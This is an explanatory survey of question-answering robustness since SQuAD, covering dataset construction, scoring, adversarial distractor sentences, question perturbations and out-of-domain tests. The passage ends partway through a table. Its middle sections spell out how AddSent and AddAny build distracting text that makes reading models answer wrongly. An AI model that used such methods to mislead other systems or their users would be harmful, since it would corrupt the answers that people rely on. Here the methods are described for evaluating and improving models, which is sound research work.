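# Robustness of question answering to ambiguous, out-of-domain and time-dependent questions, from SQuAD onwards

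## What SQuAD is and how its answers are scored

Question answering systems take a question in ordinary language and return an answer, rather than the list of documents a search engine would traditionally return. Researchers measure these systems on fixed sets of questions with known answers. A system that scores well on one set often does much worse on questions that are ambiguous, draw on unfamiliar material, have no answer in the text provided, or had a different answer last year. Robustness is the ability to keep answering such questions well, or to decline when no good answer exists. Much of the research on robustness builds on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016).

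### Answering with and without a passage

In extractive question answering, the system receives a question and a passage, and answers by selecting a span, an unbroken run of words, from the passage. SQuAD tests this kind of question answering. In open-domain question answering, the system receives no passage and answers from memory or from documents it finds itself. Finding these documents is called retrieval.

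The extractive task grew out of the open-domain one. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, described span selection as the last step of a search: the engine can often find the right document, and the system must then extract the shortest stretch of text that answers the question. An open-domain system can miss the answer in one document and find it in another, since the answer often appears in several, but a SQuAD system gets only a single paragraph.

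According to a Stanford University (2019) lecture, attempts at machine reading go back to a project at Yale around 1977. Lynette Hirschman revived the idea in 1999 with 600 questions from reading tests for schoolchildren, and a 2013 set called MCTest offered 660 short stories with four multiple-choice questions each. Both sets had good questions, but far too few to train a neural network. The large sets that existed by 2015 were generated automatically by a program that blanked out a name in a news summary, which the system then had to restore. SQuAD was the first set to offer real questions in the quantity neural networks needed.

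The early systems all ranked pieces of the passage, so none could return a word that was not in it. Rajpurkar and colleagues built the first one, which listed the grammatical phrases in the passage as candidates and scored each on features such as its length, the words its sentence shared with the question, and the grammatical path from those words to the candidate. It found the right sentence 79.3% of the time but the exact answer only about 40% of the time. The neural systems that followed learned their own features and predicted where the answer starts and ends.

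A language model, by contrast, is trained to predict words from large amounts of text, and it writes its answer instead of selecting a span. It can therefore use words that are not in the passage, draw on parametric knowledge (information stored in its trained weights), answer "I don't know", or produce a made-up answer. The chatbots of 2026 are language models, often with a search engine attached. When one answers from a page it has just retrieved, it does roughly what a SQuAD reader did.

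### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

The Stanford team sampled 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, judged by the links between articles. They dropped every paragraph shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers, people in the United States and Canada who do small paid tasks online, then earned $9 an hour writing questions about these paragraphs. They had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight each answer in the text. The instructions asked for hard questions in the worker's own words, and the team disabled copy and paste to discourage workers from reusing the paragraph's wording. The workers produced 107,785 questions with answers.

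The team then split the articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. The test set is private, so researchers submit their systems and Stanford runs them on it. In version 1.1, which most published results use, the training, development and test sets contain 87,599, 10,570 and 9,533 questions.

The workers saw the answer before they wrote the question, whereas people who type a question into a search engine usually don't know the answer yet. For example, one paragraph lists the main forms of precipitation as drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel (soft pellets of ice) and hail. A worker asked for another main form besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail. Someone who hadn't seen the list would be unlikely to ask that.

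Most of the questions also require information from only one sentence. Of the 192 questions the team inspected by hand, only 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences, though 64.1% differed in grammatical structure from the sentence with the answer and 33.3% replaced a key word with a synonym.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD compares each prediction with one or more reference answers, which count as correct. Exact match is the percentage of predictions that equal a reference answer. F1 gives a prediction partial credit for words it shares with a reference answer. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

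In the precipitation passage, droplets grow by "collision with other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". One question asks where droplets collide with ice crystals, and the reference answer is "within a cloud". If a system selects "ice crystals within a cloud", removing the article "a" leaves four words in the prediction (ice, crystals, within, cloud) and two in the reference (within, cloud).

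- Exact match: the two differ, so the score is 0.
- Precision, the share of predicted words that are in the reference: 2/4 = 0.5.
- Recall, the share of reference words that are in the prediction: 2/2 = 1.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

When a question has several reference answers, the system's answer is scored against each and the highest score counts. The final score is the average over all questions, out of 100. The team's first model reached an F1 of 51.0, and a simple word-overlap baseline reached about 20.

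Neither score measures meaning. Against the reference answer "23 November 1963", the date of the first *Doctor Who* episode, the wrong date "30 November 1963" gets an F1 of 0.67, the same as the slightly long answer about the cloud. The opposite error, a low score for a correct answer, matters more for language models. The passage gives gravity as the cause of falling precipitation, so a model that writes "Precipitation falls because of gravity" is right. But the answer's exact match is 0 and its F1 is 0.33, because four of its five words are not in the reference.

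### The human score

To measure human performance, the team collected at least two more answers to every development and test question. They showed workers the paragraphs and questions and recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes. The team treated the second answer to each question as the "human prediction" and scored it against the others.

This gave human scores of 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test questions. The same procedure gave 80.3 and 90.5 on the development questions, so using a different tenth of the articles changed human F1 by nearly four points. Later systems had to beat the version 1.1 figures, which are 82.3 and 91.2. Rajpurkar described much the same procedure for these and did not explain the rise. It could have come from changes to the reference answers or from a different choice of the worker whose answers are scored as the human's.

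Most mismatches between human answers concerned where the span should start or end, as when one worker marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Misreading the text accounts for little of the shortfall from 100. Human F1 was 95.4 when the answer was a person's name but 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, which has less obvious boundaries. Other mismatches arose because the question allowed more than one answer. *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), an article by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two gave the name of the building.

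The method also puts humans at a disadvantage. A system can match any of the reference answers, while the human stand-in has one fewer to match because its own answer is removed from the pool. One hurried worker is also a poor sample of human ability. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, acknowledged that the version 1.1 figures probably underestimate human accuracy for this reason. For SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions the passage does not answer, they gave workers a minute per question and took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers. Human exact match was 86.9, though on a different mix of questions.

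### What the format guarantees

Each SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer, the reference answers all name the same thing, and the text never changes. None of this is guaranteed when a member of the public asks a question.

SQuAD supplies the passage, so a system never has to find a source or decide whether to trust it. A question is out-of-domain if its text source, style or subject differs from the system's training data. A SQuAD test article may well cover a new subject, but it is a prominent Wikipedia article like the training articles, and the people who wrote its questions followed the same instructions.

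Because version 1.1 guarantees that the passage contains the answer, a system does not have to decide whether a question is unanswerable, meaning that the supplied passage, or any known source, does not answer it. The guarantee is imperfect. The extra workers could submit a question without marking an answer if they found none in the paragraph, and at least one of them did so for 2.6% of development and test questions. That figure is only a rough indication, since a single worker spending 24 seconds on a question may simply have missed the answer.

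The guarantee of a single answer fails more often. An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings with different correct answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 6.1% of the 192 questions they inspected "ambiguous", about a dozen. Their example is "What is the main goal of criminal punishment?", where the passage describes crime control through incapacitation and deterrence only as "a major goal". They also applied the label to questions where they simply disagreed with the worker's answer, so the 6.1% does not include only questions with two or more readings.

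SQuAD's published questions show how such cases affect scoring. In the *University of Chicago* section, one question asks which astronomer is among the alumni. The passage names two, Carl Sagan and Edwin Hubble, but all three reference answers are Sagan, so a system that picks Hubble scores zero. In the *Doctor Who* section, the reference answers to one question contradict each other. The question asks how late the first broadcast went out. It was eighty seconds late, but according to a common story, also in the passage, it was ten minutes late. One worker marked "eighty seconds" and two marked "ten minutes", so a system gets full marks for either. Another question in that section asks who relaunched the programme, and "2005" is an accepted answer.

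The last guarantee is the easiest to overlook, because the test cannot show when it is missing. A stale answer is one that was once correct and no longer is. SQuAD froze its paragraphs in 2016, and its answers are correct relative to those paragraphs. "How many actors have played Doctor Who?" has the reference answer "Twelve", a number that rises whenever the BBC casts someone new. "Who is the third riches man in America?" (the spelling is the worker's) has the answer Larry Ellison. The 2016 paper illustrates differences in grammar with a question about which Shakespeare scholar is "currently on the faculty" at Chicago. The answer is David Bevington, who died in August 2019, according to the University of Chicago's obituary, *David Bevington, preeminent Shakespeare scholar, 1931–2019* (2019). A system that selects his name from the old paragraph is still right by SQuAD's rules, but a chatbot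 that gives his name to a prospective student is wrong.

### When machines passed the human score

The first two systems on the SQuAD leaderboard to beat the human exact match score of 82.304 were one from Microsoft, with 82.650 on 3 January 2018, and one from Alibaba, with 82.440 on 5 January. Their F1 scores were still almost three points below the human score of 91.221. Another Microsoft system passed that in late September 2018 with 91.677, and Google's BERT, an early language model adapted to select spans, reached 93.160 in early October. The top entry, from July 2021, scores 90.622 exact match and 95.719 F1.

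The press accepted the January results without question. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset. The test has 9,533 questions, and Alibaba's lead over the human score equals about 13 of them.

The later margins are too wide to put down to chance, but the human baseline is weak. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, told Full Fact that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not the abilities of people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, raised the same objection to a range of language tests. They criticised SQuAD's reliance on one arbitrary worker and the modest pay, and noted that systems can exploit regularities in the data that people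 cannot see. For instance, a system trained on 87,599 examples can learn where these workers tend to begin and end a span, while a worker with 24 seconds and no feedback has to guess. The paper did not claim that people were still ahead, since that would also require a fair comparison.

A system can also score well on SQuAD without checking that the passage supports its answer, a problem that a better human baseline would not have fixed. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues blamed this partly on the guarantee that every question had an answer in the passage, which meant a system only had to pick the span that seemed most related to the question.

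## Word matching and the distracting sentences that expose it

### How a neural reader picks a span

A neural SQuAD reader gives every word in the passage two probabilities: one that the answer starts there, and one that it ends there. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, describe the calculation for a reader built on BERT. The network takes in the question and the passage as one sequence. It computes a start probability s(i) for each position i and an end probability e(j) for each position j. A span that runs from i to j gets the score

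score(i, j) = s(i) × e(j), where i ≤ j

and the reader returns the span with the highest score. Suppose the right answer has a start probability of 0.6 and an end probability of 0.7, while a wrong one has 0.3 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.42 and 0.06, so the reader returns the right one. The start probabilities add up to 1 across the passage, and so do the end probabilities. A new sentence can therefore gain probability only at the expense of the others, and some span always comes out on top, even if none of them answers the question.

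In training, the loss for one question is −log s(correct start) − log e(correct end). It shrinks as the network assigns higher probability to the correct positions, whatever clues it uses to find them. If matching words is enough to find the answers in the training data, the loss doesn't reward the network for learning a harder method.

Matching words is often enough to answer a SQuAD question. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A sentence in the passage contains both "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII", and the only person it names is John Elway, the right answer. A reader can find his name by looking for a person near the rarer words of the question, without working out anyone's age.

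Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, argue that most SQuAD answers appear in sentences built much like the question, so training rarely penalises word matching. The hand count by Rajpurkar and colleagues supports this less clearly, because most questions differed in grammar from the sentence containing the answer. But two sentences with different grammar can still share names and numbers, and even the group's simple 2016 model usually found the right sentence.

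Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, shuffled the sentences in each SQuAD 2.0 test passage, and BERT's F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5. They also trained a separate BERT model on each of five question sets. More of these models answered a question correctly when more of the question's words appeared in the passage. When a question had no answer, high overlap led more of the models to give one anyway.

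### The AddSent test

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether readers had learned much beyond such matching. They added a distractor sentence to the end of each passage, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Their main method, AddSent, produces the distractor in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" they are:

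1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. **Invent an answer of the same type.** The program assigns the right answer to one of 26 types and takes the fixed fake answer for that type, here "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 grammatical rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
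4. **Have people correct and filter it.** Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the right answer.

AddSent then tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds one of these versions at random without running the model.

In the passage about Elway, the added sentence says that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. One model changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean", although the added sentence gives no age and concerns a different game.

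Jia and Liang ran the test on 1,000 development questions with sixteen published readers, twelve of which they had not touched while designing it. They also gave the questions to crowdworkers and took a majority vote of three. The F1 scores were:

| | No distractor | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen readers, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but much of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts the worst result over up to five versions of a question. With five attempts, a group of hurried workers is likely to make at least one mistake. On AddOneSent, which gives them a single attempt, they lost only 3.4 points. When people answered wrongly, they picked a span from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

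The questions that readers still got right also suggest word matching. Of the questions one reader still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Distractors also fooled readers less often on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves the distractor with little in common with it. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) measured how much each question word had contributed to a reader's original answer, and found that distractors were 50% more likely to succeed when they contained the nouns that had contributed most.

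Another method, AddAny, does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and, at each position in turn, tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, keeping whichever most lowers the reader's expected F1 score. The resulting gibberish cut the average F1 of four readers from 75.7 to 6.7. The strings work less well on other readers, because AddAny needs a reader's probabilities and fits each string to that reader. Strings built against one reader cut its F1 to 7.6 but left the other three between 54.1 and 60.9. AddSent's distractors carried over to other readers much better.

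### Oversensitivity and overstability

Noise too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier change its label for a picture. Jia and Liang use the term oversensitivity for this kind of change in output without a change in meaning. Their distractors exploit the opposite fault, overstability, in which a model fails to respond when the meaning changes. An overstable model treats a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it were about Tesla in 1880.

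A method that reduces oversensitivity does not necessarily reduce overstability. Using a technique from image classification, Yang and colleagues trained BERT on slightly disturbed versions of its word vectors. Its F1 on AddSent rose only from 61.0 to 63.5, while its ordinary SQuAD score rose from 91.4 to 92.4. They attributed most of the AddSent gain to a general improvement in BERT's reading comprehension.

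Stronger pretrained readers handled distracting sentences better. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports an AddSent F1 of 65.7 for the smaller version of BERT and 86.5 for DeBERTa-large, a later and larger reader. Both were tested in the same setup, without any special training against distractors.

### Training on distractors

Training on passages that contain distractors gave little protection once the distractors changed. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, one of their four main readers, on such passages. They used only the first three steps of AddSent, because correcting a sentence by hand for every training question would have cost too much. BiDAF's F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor from the end of the passage to the beginning and changed the fake answers, for example from "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage",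 the retrained reader scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a reader trained without distractors. The retrained reader had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of fake answers.

Wang and Bansal repeated the experiment with a stronger reader and then removed both clues. They put each training distractor at a random place in the passage and drew its fake answer from other SQuAD answers of the same type. Examples with distractors made up 20% of the training data. The columns below give F1 by where the test distractor stood:

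| Training data | No distractor | End | Start | Random place | Start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Position was the more damaging clue. When Wang and Bansal varied the position in training but kept the fixed fake answers, the reader still scored 73.7 on the hardest test in the table. But all the distractors in these tests came from the same recipe, which combined an altered question with a borrowed answer. The 77 points therefore show that the reader could resist this kind of sentence wherever it appeared, but are weaker evidence about other kinds.

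Later work doesn't always test models with the distractor moved. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) raised the exact match score of ELECTRA-base, a small reader, from 68.9 to 88.4 on the standard AddSent test by training it on AddSent examples. One of their training mixes also contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, the same number as in the development set on which AddSent is based, so the model may have trained on passages from its own test.

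### When the question changes and the answer does not

Overstability also appears when researchers change the question and leave the passage alone. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from SQuAD questions one by one, starting with those that least affected the model's confidence, for as long as its answer stayed the same. On average, only 2.3 words remained. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In another example, the passage says where both the Panthers and the Broncos practised. The first word deleted from a question about the Broncos was "Broncos", which left no way to tell which team the question was about.

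People scored 31.7 F1 on the shortened questions and 80.6 on the full ones. Feng and colleagues then trained the model to be as uncertain as possible on shortened questions. The average length to which a question could be cut without changing the model's answer rose to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

Nobody would ask a question like "did", so it is hard to say how a model should respond to it. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, used complete questions instead. They swapped a name for another of the same kind, or a word for another of the same part of speech, and looked for cases where the model gave its original answer a higher probability. They used a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which could also respond that a question had no answer. For a question about what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish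 attack, the model correctly chose "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, it still chose "San Mateo", with 99% probability.

With a large enough search, word swaps produced such a case for 95% of questions, and name swaps for more than half. The first figure is inflated, because when Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful changes of each type, only 51% of the word swaps gave a sensible question with a different answer or no answer, compared with 84% of the name swaps. Training on unanswerable questions helped somewhat. With the smallest search, name swaps succeeded on 34% of questions for the SQuAD 2.0 reader and 70% for one trained on the original SQuAD. Training on altered questions reduced the errors further and improved scores on AddSent.

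Half of the development questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so a model that replies "no answer" to every blank question would score about 50 F1. Sen and Saffari's model scored 49.5 F1 with the question removed, so this score is weak evidence that models can answer without the full question. Their result on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, is better evidence. BERT scored 73.5 with the full question and 50.3 with only its first word.

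Negation can mislead models in a similar way. When Sen and Saffari turned questions such as "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", the Natural Questions model mostly kept its old answers and still scored 68.9 F1. The SQuAD 2.0 model almost never kept its old answers, but 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, so the model could have learned that "n't" means "no answer" without understanding negation. The same model was also oversensitive, as adding "really", "actually" or "definitely" to a question lowered its score by six points.

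### Distraction in current language models

There seems to be no published AddSent score for a language model of 2025 or 2026, so any comparison with the early readers is indirect. Newer tests mostly add whole documents instead of single sentences. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave seven models either a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the scores were:

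| Model | No distractor | Random document | Resembles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

In question answering, plainly unrelated documents now barely affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested. A random document lowered its score by three points or less on each of the three document-based question sets. Weaker models were less steady, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70 to 41 on one set. Models can still be misled by text that looks relevant, the weakness that AddSent exposed, but the effect varies widely. On SealQA, another of the three sets, question-like distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by under two points and gpt-oss-120b's by almost 23.

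Across all eleven tests, which include mathematics and tool use, Gemini's average score fell by 9% with random documents and 38% with question-like distractors. The drop of "up to 80%" in the paper's summary was for a small model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

A small amount of relevant-looking text can cause most of the loss in accuracy. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, hid one passage containing the answer among distractors in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some distractors were filler or random Wikipedia text. Others were passages found by a keyword search for the question and checked to make sure they did not contain the answer. Like AddSent's sentences, these passages shared words with the question. In one typical case, replacing the first 10% of the filler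 with them caused 58% of the accuracy loss expected from replacing all of it.

Gao and colleagues explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier words when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. If p is the share of distractors that look relevant, the attention left for the right passage is

A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

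Here a is the total pull of the distractors relative to the right passage if all were filler, b is their pull if all looked relevant, and c is the pull of the rest of the prompt. In a long prompt a and b are large, and A(p) is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1)). If a relevant-looking passage pulls 55 times as hard as filler, then when 10% of the distractors look relevant (p = 0.1), the right passage keeps 1/6.4, or 16%, of the attention it had when all were filler. Making the other 90% look relevant can only take away part of that 16%. Removing half of the misleading passages therefore helps little, and a search system does better not to retrieve them at all. The experiments used open models of 7 to 80 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial models is unknown.

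Unrelated text can affect a model even when it shares no words with the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five older open models with at most 8 billion parameters. In their example, putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other scores stay the same, that cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any other word to a third of what they were. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6. They traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and drew less support for the answer from the question. Blocking about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered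 57% of the lost accuracy and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text.

Training can also reduce the effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares its model's answers from memory with those it gave when the prompt included irrelevant documents. The documents cut the model's scores by 30–40%, and training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. The test was harsh because the prompt began with four worked examples whose documents contained the answer, which encouraged the model to look for an answer in the irrelevant documents too.

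Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that averaged 24.6 with question-like distractors. Changing the prompt barely helped, and training it to imitate good answers made it worse. Rewarding correct final answers raised the average to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for picking out the helpful text in its reasoning raised it to 33.4. However, they generated the training and test distractors by the same procedure, and Jia and Liang's retrained reader had also looked robust under that condition.

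## Accuracy on text and questions from other sources

Systems trained on SQuAD also lose accuracy on out-of-domain questions, even without planted distractors. How much they lose depends on what differs from SQuAD.

### What can differ between two question sets

Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, describe three ways test data can differ from training data. The passages can come from a different source, the questions can come from a different kind of writer, and the relation between question and passage can change, which often changes the reasoning required.

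Some question sets differ from SQuAD mainly in one respect. Natural Questions also uses Wikipedia passages, but its questions are Google searches typed by people who had not seen the passages. These questions probably share fewer words with the passages, which makes word matching less useful. DROP also uses Wikipedia passages and crowdworkers, but its questions are about quantities, so a reader may have to compare or count. In BioASQ, a medical set, experts ask about abstracts of scientific articles, which contain many terms that rarely appear in SQuAD.

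Most pairs of datasets differ in several ways, so a drop in score from one to the other can't be attributed to a single cause. One dataset can also be harder for people than another. Human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles. Measuring the effect of the passages alone requires holding everything else fixed.

### Four new SQuAD test sets

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did this by repeating the construction of SQuAD with new passages. They used the original instructions, worker qualifications and time limits, adjusted the pay for inflation, and matched the length of the passages. Their four sources were:

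- 48 other Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000, in their versions from around June 2016
- *New York Times* articles from 2015
- Reddit posts from January 2016
- Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products

Each set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions. Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on them, exactly as the developers had submitted them. For a human comparison, the graduate students and postdoc among the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set. Unlike SQuAD's crowdworkers, they first practised on 500 training questions and compared their answers with the reference answers. They scored 95.1 F1 on the original SQuAD questions, level with the best system. The table gives the F1 points lost on each new set:

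| New passages | Average system | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

People scored almost the same on Amazon reviews (92.1) as on the new Wikipedia articles (92.4). This suggests that questions about the reviews are not much harder to answer, and that the large drops in the systems' scores are due to the systems themselves.

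The new Wikipedia set rules out another explanation. Developers had compared their systems on the same SQuAD questions for years and kept the changes that raised the score. Some of those changes might have suited only these particular questions, a problem called adaptive overfitting. The drop from the old test to a new one is the sum of three parts:

drop = overfitting to the old test + effect of the new source + chance

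The new Wikipedia set comes from the same source as the original, so the part of any drop caused by a change of source should be close to zero. Chance accounts for about 0.6 points in either direction. A large drop would therefore have suggested overfitting, especially if the newest systems had lost the most.

Scores were only slightly lower on the new Wikipedia questions than on the old ones, and plotting one against the other gave an almost exactly straight line. Each extra point on the old test went with 0.92 points on the new one. The best systems lost a little more than the weak ones. XLNet, the top system, lost 2.7 points, while a version of the older BiDAF lost only 0.7. But people also lost 2.7 points, which tuning to the old test can't explain. The new reference answers may be harder to match for anyone near the top of the scale.

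Because overfitting has been largely ruled out, most of the drop in accuracy on Reddit and Amazon must come from the change of text. Miller and colleagues could not identify what about the text caused it. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions required general knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD, but differences in the kinds of reasoning required explained almost none of the drop. Differences in answer type and grammar explained only a small part.

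The averages also obscure differences between similar models. XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact match points on the *New York Times* questions, but a close variant did not, so testing only the variant would not have revealed the problem.

### Training on several question sets

One possible remedy is to train on a wider range of questions. Fisch and colleagues tested this in a competition, converting 18 question sets to SQuAD's format. Ten teams could train on six of them: SQuAD, NewsQA, Natural Questions, two sets of quiz questions with text from web searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The organisers scored the systems on the other twelve. They gave the teams sample questions from six of these sets and kept the other six secret.

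The winning system, D-Net from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve unfamiliar sets, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT baseline. On new questions from the six training sets, the two systems scored 84.1 and 76.3. D-Net therefore lost 11.6 points on the unfamiliar sets and the baseline lost 14.5. Most of D-Net's 10.7-point lead on the unfamiliar sets reflected better performance overall, since it also led by 7.8 points on the training sets. Its largest gain over the baseline was on DROP, where it scored 61.5 compared with 43.5.

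The choice of pretrained model mattered more than most special training methods. The three best systems all used XLNet, and one of them, D-Net, combined it with another model. One team trained its reader so that a second network could not identify which question set an example came from, which was meant to keep the reader from relying on patterns peculiar to one set. This method added 1.9 points to the score of a small version of BERT but only 0.4 to that of a large one.

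Training on examples from the new source helped but did not make up for a weaker model. Fisch and colleagues trained their BERT baseline further on each of six test sets in turn, using between 674 and 2,948 questions from that set. Its average score rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one set, where a program had generated the questions from a limited number of templates.

Moving to new material is harder than the competition's results suggest, because the organisers kept SQuAD's guarantee that the passage contains the answer. They discarded questions the passage doesn't answer and kept only the DROP questions whose answer is a span of text.

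Miller and colleagues also tested the competition's systems on their own test sets. On the Reddit and Amazon questions, Apple's entry, Delphi, beat every system trained only on SQuAD. Many of the other entries showed little or no extra robustness despite their broader training, and all of them scored well below humans.

### Which models lose least

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compares more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. It uses SQuAD as the in-domain test and 15 other datasets, including the four by Miller and colleagues, as out-of-domain tests.

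A better model usually scores higher on every test, so a high out-of-domain score alone does not show that a model copes unusually well with change. Awadalla and colleagues therefore fitted a line that predicts the average out-of-domain F1 of a fully SQuAD-trained model from its SQuAD F1. They call the distance above this line effective robustness:

effective robustness = actual out-of-domain score − score predicted from SQuAD

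If the line predicts 60 for a model and it scores 65, its effective robustness is 5 points.

Most models lay close to the line. The type of network made no difference, and size had little effect beyond what the SQuAD score already predicted. Training only a small part of the network did not help, and neither did two methods designed to make models more robust.

Models given few or no SQuAD examples did better than the line predicted. Some received only the passage and the question (zero-shot), while others also received a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning). Models trained on a small number of examples also kept some of this advantage if they wrote their answers instead of selecting a span. Increasing the GPT models' training examples from 16 to 1,024 improved their SQuAD scores but reduced their effective robustness, apparently because further training fitted them to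 SQuAD at the expense of more general abilities.

The best SQuAD-trained model scored more than 10 points higher than the best in-context model on SQuAD and about the same on the other sets. In 2022, a developer who switched to prompting would therefore have seen a smaller drop in accuracy but no better results on unfamiliar questions. Comparing drops is also slightly unfair to the trained models, because a model that never trained on SQuAD has less of an advantage there to lose.

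The pattern did not hold on every dataset. On SearchQA, which pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google, improvements on SQuAD carried over only weakly. Most of the prompted models had no advantage there, though GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT did. On DROP, the scores of SQuAD-trained models rose quickly only after their SQuAD F1 passed about 70, so extrapolating from weaker models would have underestimated the later gains.

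### Why a better SQuAD score usually carries over

Among the systems Miller and colleagues tested, each extra point on SQuAD was associated with 1.36 extra points on the Amazon reviews. A version of BiDAF that scored 77.2 on SQuAD scored 21.0 points lower on the reviews, while the XLNet variant that scored 94.9 on SQuAD dropped only 9.2 points. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly strong correlations in image recognition, across many kinds of model and amounts of training.

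*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of image classifiers, offers a simple model of how such a line can arise. Suppose every test is a mixture of easy and hard questions, and that a model which improves on the easy ones improves on the hard ones at a fixed rate. Let SQuAD be 80% easy and another set only 40% easy:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | SQuAD | Other set |
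|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 50 | 78 | 64 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 90 | 80 |

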